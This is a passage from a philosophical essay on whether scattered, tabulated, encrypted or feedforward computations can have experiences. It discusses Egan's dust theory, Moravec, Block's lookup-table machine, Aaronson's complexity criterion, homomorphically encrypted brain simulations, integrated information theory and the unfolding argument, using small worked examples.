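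Calculating the last state is an even bigger difficulty. Egan concedes that calculating the state of a simulated brain and body after ten seconds would almost certainly require calculating thousands of states in between. The two-cell machine has a shortcut only because it repeats so soon. A reader, Jack Boyce, told Egan about Hashlife, an algorithm that sometimes skips huge numbers of steps in John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Egan doubts that anything like it would work efficiently for a human body, because Hashlife helps little with configurations that carry out complex computations.

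He suggests rescuing the trial by having the computer first calculate all the states in some unusual code. Only states in the ordinary code would count as official, and the computer could then produce those in any order. But by then it would already have gone through the ten seconds in the normal order, with each state leading to the next. Someone who thinks experience depends on a running program can say that the man had his ten seconds of experience during this first calculation. Durham could avoid this reply only by assuming that states in the unusual code don't count, and he can't consistently assume that, because the dust theory depends on the code making no difference.

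### Why the Copy notices nothing

Suppose the Copy counts aloud from one to ten during a scrambled trial. His state at "ten" contains a memory of having just said "nine", and his state at "nine" contains a memory of "eight". If we ask him at the end whether anything felt odd, his answer depends on his state at that moment. That state is the same as after a normal run, because Durham's computer has calculated it correctly. So the Copy says everything felt normal.

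He would say this whether or not the scrambling had affected his experience. He would also say it if he had experienced nothing during the ten seconds and the computer had loaded the final state from a disk. His report has a probability of 1 whether or not the order of the states matters, so it should not change anybody's opinion. If he had reported something strange, Durham would have had to look for a mistake in the calculation.

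Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing, and says that the Copy in the novel realises this. Durham and his Copies continue the experiments partly in case something surprises them. Egan calls this arguably irrational, though not absurd for somebody obsessed with such ideas.

The same point applies to the Copy's private conviction that nothing has changed, even though he has the experience and we only hear about it. When he judges that the last ten seconds were continuous, he relies on his memory of them, and the final state would contain that memory however the computer had produced it. He can be sure at most of what he is experiencing as he makes the judgement.

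### Moravec's clock

If the trials are not evidence for the dust theory, it needs another argument. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reached nearly the same conclusion by considering what makes something a simulation. Moravec (1996) had already published an essay with the same title in Telepolis.

Moravec begins with a person living in a simulated world. The relationships inside the simulation would be the same even if the computer ran slowly, intermittently, or backwards and forwards in time, or stored its numbers in Roman numerals instead of binary. To see the simulated world from outside, an observer has to translate the computer's states into pictures. Some translations are quick and others would take an impractical amount of computation, but he sees no obvious point at which they stop being translations. He therefore allows all of them, including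 an enormous table that lists a picture for every state.

There is always a table that maps the ticks of a clock onto the history of any world. This is Putnam's labelling of the rock on a larger scale. Moravec notices that even the clock is unnecessary, since an observer could read the table at any pace without it. Putnam and Searle thought such results counted against computational theories of mind, but Moravec accepts them. He adopts Plato's view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anybody thinks of them, and holds that every interpretation of a process is a reality in its own right. On this view, a brain, a robot or a book is only a way of looking at a mind that exists anyway.

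In a short sequel, *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) argues that a mind needs no outside interpreter. In his thought experiment, an experimenter builds a conscious program in a sealed computer, along with a box that translates its states into speech. He dies on the way home, and the box is destroyed. Years later, somebody finds his notes and builds another box, and the program describes at length what it did in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the program was observing itself all along. But he says that once we accept minds that only they themselves can recognise, we also admit every possible interpretation that contains a self-aware observer.

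The example supports his first conclusion much better than his second. The program could tell its story because the events in the sealed computer left traces that affected what it said later. Those traces were there even when nobody had a box, and any correct box would have revealed the same story. With the clock, a different table would give a different story, and nothing that happened in the clock would make either one correct. We can therefore accept that a mind can exist without an observer without accepting that every table reveals one.

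Moravec thinks all suffering already exists among the possible worlds, and he accepts that someone who runs a simulation full of people in agony therefore isn't necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters. He thinks the simulation would mainly harm people who watched it, or anyone whom an escaped mind later troubled. The dust theory has a similar consequence for Durham, who wants to launch a world that will carry on in the dust after its computers stop. Shalizi points out that if the theory is true, that world already exists, whatever Durham does. Nobody would need to join saved states into a stream either, because every state would already belong to every stream it fits.

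### Whether scattered states are even correlated

The natural objection to the dust theory is that a series of states can't form an experience unless the earlier ones cause the later ones. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes this condition precise. It says there is a "causal bridge" between two successive states of a system only if changing the earlier one, with outside conditions fixed, would change the probabilities for the later one. At least one path of influence must also run through the system itself, and there must be no moment when every such path ends and something outside alone produces the later state. The two-cell machine passes, and it could pass even if we replaced all its material between steps. The player fails because its counter sets the cells. States in the dust fail more completely, since changing one has no effect on the next.

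Egan answers this objection by saying that the whole point of the dust theory is that "there is nothing more to causality than the correlations between states". If he is right, the dust can't have the correlations but lack causation.

This is a respectable view of causation. In the eighteenth century, David Hume defined a cause as one thing followed by another, where everything like the first is followed by something like the second. On a theory of this kind, 10 causes 11 in the two-cell machine because 11 follows whenever the machine is at 10, and no hidden force has to pass between them.

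The dust doesn't meet even this standard. Suppose a huge number of grains each hold 10, 11, 01 or 00 at random, with equal probability. Any grain then has a one in four chance of holding 11, whatever the other grains hold, so the grains are uncorrelated. If we pick out a 10, then an 11, then an 01, and write them down in a row, the pattern comes from our picking. Somebody else could pick 10, then 00, then 11 from the same grains and claim to have found a machine with a different rule.

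A defender could reply that "next" doesn't mean next in our space and time. On the dust theory, the people in a stream have their own space and time, and in their time 11 always follows 10. This makes the theory consistent, but it also makes the regularity trivial. The grains obey the two-cell rule because we used that rule to decide which grain comes next, and they would obey any other rule if we used it to choose the order. A regularity theory needs an order that doesn't depend on the rule, such as the order of events in time, so that the events could have turned out irregular.

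Causes could supply that order even if places and times didn't. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) describes a cellular automaton made of switches with no visible grid, so nobody can tell by looking which are neighbours. We could reconstruct the grid by finding out which switches affect which others. A mind could therefore be spread out in space without needing an interpreter. We can't reconstruct anything from the dust this way, because no grain affects any other.

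So even if Egan's view of causation is correct, the dust still lacks causes. The defender's best remaining option is to say that our own world is in the same position, because its order in time is also just one of countless arrangements of the dust. Egan says he has yet to hear a convincing purely logical refutation, and Shalizi, who took half a day to argue himself out of the theory, still wasn't completely certain that it was wrong. But if our world is only one of these arrangements, we can ask whether it looks like a typical one.

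### Too much order

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, and he objects that our universe would be atypical if the theory were true. The universe is much more orderly than it would have to be just to contain observers with a lasting sense of their own existence. If every arrangement containing such observers were real, he says, arrangements in which the observers were surrounded by chaos would outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one.

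A simple count shows that this is, if anything, far too cautious. Orderly data can be compressed, meaning that a shorter description is enough to reproduce it exactly. A million 0s in a row need only a short instruction. Take all the binary strings of length *n*, of which there are 2ⁿ, and ask how many have a description more than *k* bits shorter than themselves. Such a description can have at most *n* − *k* − 1 bits, and the number of binary strings that short is

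1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

Each description reproduces only one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ strings, or fewer than one in 2ᵏ, can be compressed by more than *k* bits.

Suppose that a million bits describe an observer's surroundings. Fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the possible surroundings can be compressed by more than 100 bits, or 0.01 per cent of their length. A world in which every electron has the same charge and distant stars obey the same laws as the sun can be compressed far more than that. The count still applies to the surroundings if we hold the observer's own state fixed. So we can't explain the order by saying that only an orderly world could contain somebody to notice it, since an observer needs a working memory but not orderly stars.

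The count also applies to the future. The dust contains every possible next moment for you, and in almost all of them your surroundings dissolve into noise. If the pure theory were true and every arrangement counted equally, you should expect that to happen now. A believer might reply that it happens constantly and that you are in one of the rare moments with orderly memories, but then your memories of learning any physics, or of reading any argument for the dust theory, would not be reliable evidence of what happened. Zuboff's Spoilar was in much the same position, because his theory of the brain undermined his reasons for believing in brains.

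The calculation assumes that all arrangements count equally. If the dust is endless, there are infinitely many arrangements, and "most" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to weigh them. Moravec weighs them unequally. He says that we are more likely to come across the number 5 than the number 53783425456, because the longer number needs more digits to fall into place. Similarly, he thinks we probably live in the simplest world that can produce us. In a mailing-list post, *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, Moravec (1999) describes the simplest universes as those that need the least initial information. On his view, physical laws stay the same from one moment to the next because that is the simplest way for our minds to continue, at least until we die. After that, he expects our consciousness to go on in some other possible world.

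Whether this works depends on what the random digits are. If a monkey types a million characters straight onto a page, a page of identical letters is as unlikely as any particular page of gibberish, but the result is far more likely to be gibberish because there are far more such pages. Moravec's comparison of the possible worlds to a library of all possible books has the same problem. A shorter book takes fewer choices to reach in his library, but a million repeated letters take as many choices as a million random ones.

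If the monkey instead types programs into a computer, a program 100 bits shorter than another is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to come up by chance, and a short program can print a vast, orderly world. This gives Moravec the preference for simple laws that he wants, but only if something runs the programs, or if we weight worlds as though something did. The dust theory was supposed to show that experience needs no rule connecting one state to the next, but Moravec has to reintroduce such a rule to explain why the next state is usually an orderly one.

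Egan never worked out what should replace the pure theory. At the end of the novel, two simulated worlds compete to be the primary reality. He says that he wrote this ending to express his feeling that some deeper principle must be at work, and that he still couldn't make the idea precise.

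## From 2008: lookup tables, encrypted runs and the cost of decoding

Moravec could interpret a clock as a mind only by using an enormous table that lists a picture for every tick. A table can also hold everything a mind would say. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) described a machine that keeps up a conversation by looking up every reply in a list. Philosophers now call a robot that works this way Blockhead.

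### A conversation from a list

Block's programmers consider every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. They keep the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would have given. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the questioner then types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

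A 100-word conversation using a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. The programmers can throw out the nonsense, and in another version of the machine they store only one reply to each thing the questioner might say. But if the questioner supplies half the words, the programmers still have to prepare for about 10²⁰⁰ possibilities.

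A machine that works out its answers can be much smaller than one that looks them up. Block's two-state device announces whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose it can also receive 0s, which don't change the count. Its two states are enough for an input of any length. A table with a row for every sequence of 100 digits needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, and has no row for a sequence of 101 digits.

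Block says that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He was writing about intelligence, but someone who thinks experience depends on a running program or on causal structure has a similar reason to deny that the machine has experiences, because it only searches a list and doesn't do what Aunt Bertha's brain does. Even someone who thinks stored data is enough for experience can deny it, because the list contains her words but none of the brain states that would have led to them.

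### Where the table came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a lookup table that produces philosophy papers about consciousness is so improbable that something must explain it. The obvious explanation, he argues, is that somebody took a detailed description of a brain and calculated its response to every possible input. Those calculations would have created vast numbers of people, some of them in extreme pain. On this account, the table's words about consciousness come from somebody conscious, just as the words heard over a mobile phone do.

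A philosopher might say instead that a factory made every possible table and somebody picked the right one. Yudkowsky then looks for the consciousness in whatever picked that table. If the philosopher insists that the table was picked by pure chance, Yudkowsky points to the philosopher, who chose to discuss this case.

Block compares his machine to a two-way radio but notes a difference, which also applies to the phone. The person at the other end of a radio has to hear a question before answering it, whereas Block's programmers finished their work before the conversation began and never see what the questioner types. So if the only experience took place while somebody was calculating the table, it ended before anyone used the table, and consulting the table adds none, however often it is done. The program view implies the same about the finished pages of Einstein's book.

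Yudkowsky explains why the table sounds conscious, but this doesn't show that it isn't conscious, because a conscious author could produce a conscious table. For a table that turned up by chance, he only gives his opinion that it wouldn't be conscious, since there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. One commenter replied that he had no problem with a conscious table.

### Pelczar's case for the table

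Pelczar argues for the commenter's view in detail in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. In his version of Blockhead, a computer running an Excel workbook replaces the brain and communicates with the body by radio. Each sheet has three columns, which list possible states of the senses, the signals to send to the muscles, and the number of the next sheet to open. With only one sheet, the system would always respond to the same input in the same way, so it couldn't learn.

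Pelczar identifies beliefs, desires and intelligence with a brain's input-output properties. These are the states of its input and output surfaces, together with the ways its outputs depend on earlier inputs. He gives two arguments:

- Beliefs are what directly produce the behaviour that we take as evidence of belief. The brain's input-output properties produce that behaviour, so beliefs are input-output properties.
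- Evolution selected brains mainly for their intelligence and other cognitive traits. It also selected them mainly for whatever makes bodies behave in useful ways, which is their input-output properties. So the cognitive traits are input-output properties.

He doesn't think that experiences are physical properties of any kind. But he argues that, by the laws of nature, two brains with the same input-output properties have the same experiences. For this he adapts Chalmers's dancing argument:

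1. Blocky has a brain just like yours, except that a workbook replaces his visual cortex and exchanges the same signals with the rest of the brain.
2. A switch exchanges Blocky's workbook for your visual cortex. Flipping it leaves the input-output properties of his brain as they were.
3. So Blocky's beliefs stay the same, including his belief that his visual experience is steady.
4. A sane, sober person can't be wrong about whether their visual experience has suddenly vanished or changed colour. So Blocky's experience stays the same too.
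5. After the switch, his brain is physically just like yours was, so he must have had experiences like yours all along.

This is harder for Chalmers to answer than Bishop's case, in which the parts replay a fixed recording, because the workbook has a row for every input, so Blocky can answer unexpected questions about what he sees.

Mallah would reject the fourth step, because he thinks a brain can lose part of its experience without noticing. The argument is also weaker when Pelczar extends it to Blockhead, whose whole brain is a workbook. Blocky has most of a human brain to form beliefs with, but Blockhead has beliefs only if the right inputs and outputs are enough for belief. The case for Blockhead therefore depends entirely on Pelczar's first two arguments.

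The main objection to them is that the wiring between input and output matters too. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that Blockhead lacks the right causal links between earlier and later thoughts, because somebody wrote nearly everything down in advance and only the open sheet changes. Pelczar answers that Blockhead's later responses do depend on its earlier states, since these determine which sheet is open. He also thinks it doesn't matter that somebody wrote the sheets in advance. He imagines a demon with a notebook that describes every state Pelczar's brain could be in. At each moment, the demon looks at the brain's earlier states and its input, finds the right page, and puts the brain into the next state. Pelczar says he would still have all his beliefs.

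He is probably right about the demon, but the demon has a whole brain to work with. Lee Corbin's *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups* (2008) describes a table that works rather like the notebook, using each complete state as the address of the next one. For the two-cell machine, this takes four places in memory. Place 10 holds 11, place 11 holds 01, place 01 holds 10, and place 00 holds 00. If somebody changes A, the device looks in a different place and may put a different digit in B. The device therefore meets Chalmers's conditions for running the two-cell program, although Corbin denied that a table of this kind could be conscious. Blockhead's workbook contains only inputs, outputs and sheet numbers, with nothing that corresponds to A and B. So we can accept the use of a prepared table and still object to the one Blockhead uses.

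Pelczar's first argument doesn't remove this objection. A glass breaks when dropped because of the bonds in it, and a brain's outputs depend on its inputs in a certain way because of its wiring. If beliefs are whatever produces the behaviour, there is at least as much reason to identify them with the wiring as with the way outputs depend on inputs.

Others object to Blockhead's inefficiency. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Pelczar replies that a wasteful brain could still think, just as warm-blooded animals regulate their temperature although they use more energy than cold-blooded ones. This seems right in principle. In practice, julianrdcosta argues in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that even a civilisation far beyond ours couldn't build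 a true table of this size. A device that behaved like Blockhead and fitted into the universe would have to work out most of its answers.

### Taking away the waterfall

Somebody does the computing for Block's machine in advance by writing the table, and somebody does it for Putnam's rock by choosing the labels. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses this point to answer the argument that a rock, or in his example a waterfall, runs every program.

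To use a waterfall to help us choose chess moves, we would need one method for translating a chess position into a starting state of the water and another for translating the water's final state into a move. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any translation that worked would solve the chess problem itself, so we could take away the waterfall and still get the moves. With a chess computer, however, someone who can't play chess can read the move off the screen.

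*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) states the criterion more exactly. We can show that a waterfall and a chess program are equivalent in any interesting sense only by using a translation method too weak to solve chess problems on its own. The two-cell machine is too small for this test, because anyone who can read two digits can also work out the next two.

Aaronson gives a good reason to deny that the waterfall contributes anything to the chess, though he doesn't prove that no clever translation exists. His criterion is less useful for excluding the two-cell player or Block's table, which are both easy to read because somebody did the hard work beforehand. To exclude them, we have to count the work of preparing the device as well as reading it, which brings us back to Yudkowsky's question about where the table came from.

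To apply the criterion to experience, we need another premise. One option is that a system has an experience only if an outsider could read the right computation in it without much effort. Another is that a system has an experience only if the system itself does the work of the computation. The second premise also excludes the waterfall, and it is more plausible, because a toothache doesn't seem to depend on how good other people are at decoding. The two premises usually give the same result, but they can give different results for an encrypted computer.

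### Computing on data in disguise

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. One proposed use is to scan encrypted data for illegal content (Internet Society, *Homomorphic Encryption*, 2023).

We can disguise the two-cell machine in a simple way. Choose two secret digits as a mask, and flip each cell whose mask digit is 1. Then run the usual rule on the disguised cells. To recover the real state, update the mask by the same rule and flip the digits back. If the real machine starts at 10 and the mask at 11, we get:

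| | Disguised cells | Mask | Real state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01 | 11 | 10 |
| After one step | 10 | 01 | 11 |
| After two steps | 11 | 10 | 01 |
| After three steps | 01 | 11 | 10 |

If we chose the mask at random, someone who sees only the disguised 01 at the start can't tell which of the four states it stands for. But each disguised state leads to the next under a fixed rule.

This simple disguise can fail Aaronson's test. If the mask starts at 10 instead, the disguised cells start at 00 and stay there. The mask goes through 10, 11 and 01, so whoever updates the mask is running the program, and the machine does none of the computation.

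A fully homomorphic scheme avoids this problem:

1. The programmer turns the program into a circuit of logic gates, and turns the gates into additions and multiplications. For single digits, AND is multiplication, and XOR is addition if 1 + 1 counts as 0.
2. The owner encrypts the starting state. The encryption adds some randomness, so a 1 has many possible encrypted forms, and so does a 0.
3. The computer replaces every addition and multiplication with an encrypted version, which takes two encrypted numbers and gives an encrypted form of the answer.
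4. The owner decrypts the result with a secret key.

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing-list post, imagines running a simulated brain while it is encrypted. The owner gives a stranger an encrypted brain state, the stranger's computer runs it for a simulated year without using the secret key, and the owner decrypts the result to find the brain a year older. Decrypting the final state takes about the same effort whether the run was short or long, so the computer must have carried out the simulation. Its states look random without the key, but each one still depends systematically on the one before.

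### A mind without a key

Aaronson asked in his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* whether an encrypted simulation would be conscious if somebody lost the key. Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2025) argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that it probably would be. She assumes that an ordinary computer running a brain simulation can be conscious, and that nobody can break the encryption in a reasonable time. Cryptographers generally believe that such encryption is possible but haven't proved it.

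Taylor imagines a company that uses simulated people as workers and encrypts them in the hope of getting the work done without anybody experiencing it. The workers might even write papers about consciousness. The key is at first close to the computer, and she doubts that adding a layer of encryption would remove the workers' experience. Moving the key one centimetre away shouldn't make a difference either, and the company could repeat this until the key was a light-year away. If somebody then destroyed the key, the workers' experience could hardly depend on such a distant event. If somebody later guessed it, it would be strange for the experience to have stopped and started again.

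Maudlin's supervenience thesis leads to the same conclusion more quickly. The key does nothing during the run, like the idle copies of Klara in Olympia, so destroying it would not change the computer's activity. If experience depends only on that activity, the key makes no difference to the experience, wherever it is.

Taylor draws a much more surprising conclusion. An encrypted person could know what they were thinking, while somebody who knew the complete physical state of the universe couldn't work it out in any reasonable time. She sees three possibilities:

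- Some facts about minds can't be worked out efficiently even from everything that is real.
- Whatever underlies physics can compute more powerfully than physics allows.
- Reality contains information beyond the physical facts, such as facts about larger patterns.

She favours the second or third, and concludes that strict physicalism is probably false.

In the replies to the post, J Bostock finds the first option the most natural and sees no reason why someone who knows the physical state of his brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Another commenter compares the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light may fix how the rainbow looks even if nobody could efficiently calculate its appearance from every particle. Taylor answers that the rainbow may not be a hard case, and that if it is, it raises the same problem. She suspects that if producing an experience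 takes a hard computation, that computation must be happening somewhere.

But the encrypted computer is still running a computation, and only an outsider has to search for the key. One commenter makes nearly this point, saying that a brain already has its own computing power and shouldn't need more to make its experiences real. Physicalists claim that the physical facts fix the mental facts, not that anyone could calculate the mental facts from the physical ones in a feasible amount of time. Taylor's argument for the encrypted mind is therefore much stronger than her argument against physicalism.

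A further objection is that two keys might reveal two different minds in the same run. The disguised two-cell machine has this problem, since cells that stay at 00 can represent the full cycle under one mask and a permanent 00 under another. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm could reproduce a particular person's experiences. Taylor replies that almost all short keys would produce only noise. A 10,000-bit key allows at most 2^10,000 ways to decrypt a given state, while a brain state of a billion bits has 2^1,000,000,000 possible values, so a wrong key would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce another mind by accident. This doesn't rule out a scheme deliberately designed to hold two minds, and Taylor doesn't know whether one is possible.

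If experience depends on a running program, destroying the key makes no difference to it, because the program is still running. The same is true if experience depends on causal structure, because each encrypted digit still depends on the right earlier ones and would have been different if those had been different. Encryption adds a lot of machinery between one digit and the next, so someone who thinks consciousness depends on the detailed wiring might deny that the computer was conscious even while the key existed.

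Someone who thinks stored data is enough for consciousness has to decide which ways of reading the data count. If every way counts, the key is irrelevant, but Putnam's rock is conscious too. If a reading counts only when somebody could actually carry it out, the experience disappears with the key, although nothing in the computer has changed. A better requirement is that a short, quick method of decoding exists, whether or not anybody knows it. The encrypted data still meets this requirement after the key is gone. The rock doesn't, because labelling its states requires either a table as long as the run or running the program. But this view implies that the encrypted states would be conscious even if they were stored on a disk and nobody ran them.

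Pelczar's view leads to the least definite answer. When a device with the key translates the signals going into and out of the computer, the whole system can have the same inputs and outputs as a human brain. Without that device, the outputs look like noise. Pelczar discusses a similar case in which explorers find living alien brains in vats, with inputs and outputs unlike any they know. He thinks the explorers might have reason to believe that the brains had minds, but couldn't say anything definite about what those minds contained.

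## From 2014: the causal structure of the hardware against that of the program

A brain simulation, encrypted or not, follows the brain's rule but runs on hardware wired nothing like a brain. "The causal graph" could therefore mean the graph of the simulated system, in which neurons affect neurons, or that of the physical machine, in which transistors affect transistors. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on causal structure has to say which graph they mean.

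*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains the choice in terms of what a copy of a brain has to preserve to preserve consciousness. Computational functionalists think the algorithm is enough, while integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, requires the copy to preserve the way the physical parts constrain one another. A silicon chip could do that, so IIT doesn't require neurons.

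### Two gates and a processor

We can build the two-cell machine from an XOR gate for A and a copying gate for B, which update at the same moment.

We can also simulate it on a small processor that does one thing at a time. The processor has memory bits *a* and *b*, a spare bit *t*, and a counter that goes round 1, 2, 3 and selects an instruction:

1. Set *t* to *a* XOR *b*.
2. Set *b* to *a*.
3. Set *a* to *t*.

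One pass through the instructions does the work of one step of the gates. When the machine is at 01, for example, the pass goes like this:

| | *a* | *b* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After instruction 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After instruction 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After instruction 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gates go straight from 01 to 10, while the processor's *a* and *b* pass through 00 on the way. The two-cell machine can never leave 00, but the processor does because *t* still holds a 1.

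The links between different memory bits also change from one instruction to the next:

```
Instruction 1:   a ---> t,  b ---> t
Instruction 2:   a ---> b
Instruction 3:   t ---> a
```

If we look only at the start and end of each pass, the new *a* depends on the old *a* and *b*, and the new *b* depends on the old *a*. The two gates have this same causal graph, but we never find it if we look at every instruction.

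### What IIT measures

Supporters of IIT use introspection to list properties that they think every experience has, such as being unified, and then ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that the basis of an experience must be a set of interacting units with a maximum of irreducible cause-effect power, and that the quality of the experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of those units in their current state (Albantakis, 2025, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*).

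The calculation begins with a transition probability matrix, which gives the probability of each next state from every possible current state. For the two gates it is:

| Now | Next 00 | Next 10 | Next 11 | Next 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cause-effect structure describes what the units' current states imply about their past and future. If gates A and B are both 1 (state 11), A's value implies that the two gates had different values one step earlier, and B's value implies that A was 1. Together, these imply that the previous state was 10.

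The next step in IIT is to test whether the whole does anything that its parts would not do separately. A simplified test is to cut the links in one direction between two parts, replace the missing signals with coin tosses, and see how much harder it becomes to predict the next state. From 10, the intact gates are certain to go to 11. If we cut the link from A to B, B becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so we lose one bit of information. Cutting the link from B to A also loses one bit. The score is the smallest loss from any such cut, so the gates score one bit. The full calculation applies a similar test to the past. In version 4.0 of the theory, φ_s is the score of the system as a whole and Φ is the total amount of structure it supports, though many papers use a single symbol for the measure of consciousness.

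A purely feedforward system, in which influence runs only from earlier parts to later ones, always scores zero. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the paper that set out version 3.0, gives the example of a photodiode whose detector drives an output. The detector has no cause inside the system, and the output has no effect inside it. In the simplified test, cutting the links from the output back to the detector makes no difference, because there are no such links.

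But a silent neuron may contribute to an experience. If its connections work, other neurons would have responded had it fired, so its silence affects what they do next. The two gates still score one bit at 00, where both are off and nothing ever changes. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts that a system stuck in one state might have an experience, perhaps of "pure presence".

IIT therefore conflicts with Maudlin's supervenience thesis if "activity" means only what the parts actually do. Suppose we count the catch that springs only at 00 as part of the gates' wiring, and start at 10. If we replace A's signal to B with a coin toss, B will be 1 whichever way the coin lands, because the catch would set it to 1 if A were 0. That cut now makes no difference, so the score falls from one bit to zero, although the catch never springs. The score thus depends on the full set of counterfactuals,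 and IIT's defenders have to accept that an idle part can destroy the unity of a system.

According to Albantakis, researchers are now testing the predictions that silent neurons contribute to experience and that a change in connections can change experience without changing activity. But a person can't report a difference unless the activity that produces the report also differs, so such a test can at most keep activity constant in one part of the brain while it changes elsewhere.

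Proponents of IIT agree with many functionalists that causal structure matters and that different materials can support the same experience. *When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that the two sides look at systems at different levels of resolution. IIT is still incompatible with computational functionalism, because under IIT, running the right program is not enough for consciousness.

### A computer that simulates another system

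In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to pairs of small systems made of on-off units. One system in each pair was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other and was fully functionally equivalent to it. By IIT's principles, the two were not equivalent in experience, and this held whatever the simulated system did. They conclude that, if IIT is right, a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brains, without having our experiences.

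The small processor makes this less surprising. On the simplified test, its three memory bits score zero at every instruction. During instruction 1, for example, *a* and *b* keep their old values, so cutting the links from *t* to them changes nothing. The score is still zero if we include the counter, because nothing in memory affects the counter. A different program would change what the bits do, but they would still change one at a time.

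A functionalist could object that we should look at whole passes, over which *a* and *b* would score one bit, like the gates. IIT allows the relevant units to be larger than the smallest physical parts, but only if their own causal power justifies it. A defender of IIT can reply that a pass works only because the counter keeps moving, so the analysis has to include the counter. This reply is less decisive for a real computer, where data in memory often determines which instruction comes next. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch expect a digital computer to have a very low but nonzero Φ, because what each transistor does next depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine.

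Findlay and colleagues' argument shows only what follows if IIT is true, so a functionalist who rejects IIT can accept every calculation in it. To decide between IIT and functionalism, we would need evidence for or against IIT, and the unfolding argument is supposed to show that no such evidence is possible.

### The unfolding argument

The two gates influence each other in a loop, but we can get the same states without a loop by laying out four pairs of cells in a row and letting each pair set the next by the two-cell rule. If the first pair holds 10, the next three become 11, 01 and 10. Each step needs another pair, so a million steps would need about two million cells. Since no cell affects an earlier one, IIT gives the whole row a score of zero.

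The row is more than a recording, because changing the second pair from 11 to 10 makes the third pair 11, as the rule requires. A functionalist who accepts that a computation can move from one place to another, as data does in a computer with virtual memory, can say that the row runs the two-cell program for three steps.

Supporters of IIT knew about such replacements. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch note that a feedforward network can approximate the input-output behaviour of any neural network with feedback, as long as there is a limit on how many steps the computation takes. The replacement will generally need many more parts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a small example with exact numbers:

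- In the looped network, each of four units has a value of +1 or −1. A unit's next value is the product of the other three units' values, except that random noise sometimes flips it. The four units get the right value with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85.
- In the feedforward chain, a coin toss sets the first unit, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 69.7 per cent of the time.

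We take the first unit as the input in both systems and read the output two steps later. In the looped network, the other three units' starting values each appear twice in the product and cancel out, so apart from the noise the first unit returns to its starting value. It matches the input with a probability of 0.577616. The third unit of the chain matches its input with the same probability, since copying a value twice gives the right answer if neither step makes an error or both do. The integrated information is 0.28 bits in the looped network and zero in the chain. The two systems match only for this choice of input, output and delay, but an experimenter who treats them as closed boxes observes nothing else.

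Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use such pairs against every theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure. Their targets include IIT and recurrent processing theory, which holds that visual experience begins when later areas of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field rest on people's reports about their experience.
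2. For any network with loops, there is a feedforward network with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We can't assume at the start that some measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the brain and consciousness is what we want to discover.

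So if a causal structure theory allows the feedforward network to be conscious, it is false. If it rules this out, no experiment can support that claim, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

They imagine replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same nerve signals. The rest of the brain works as before, and the person still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to their ears. Conversely, engineers could insert a device with an enormous Φ into a feedforward network, followed by a second device that undoes the first one's effect on the signal. The network would behave as before, but by IIT's measure it would be highly conscious. It might even report seeing a cat while IIT implied that it was smelling ham.

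Doerig and colleagues think their argument does not apply to functionalist theories. According to global workspace theory, for instance, we are conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. A feedforward network can also broadcast information, by copying it from layer to layer so that other networks can read it at any point.

But a theory about broadcasting also concerns what happens inside a system. Block's machine could give the same reports as a person by looking them up in a list, without broadcasting anything. If two systems giving the same reports is a problem for IIT, it seems to be a problem for global workspace theory too.

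### Replies to the unfolding argument

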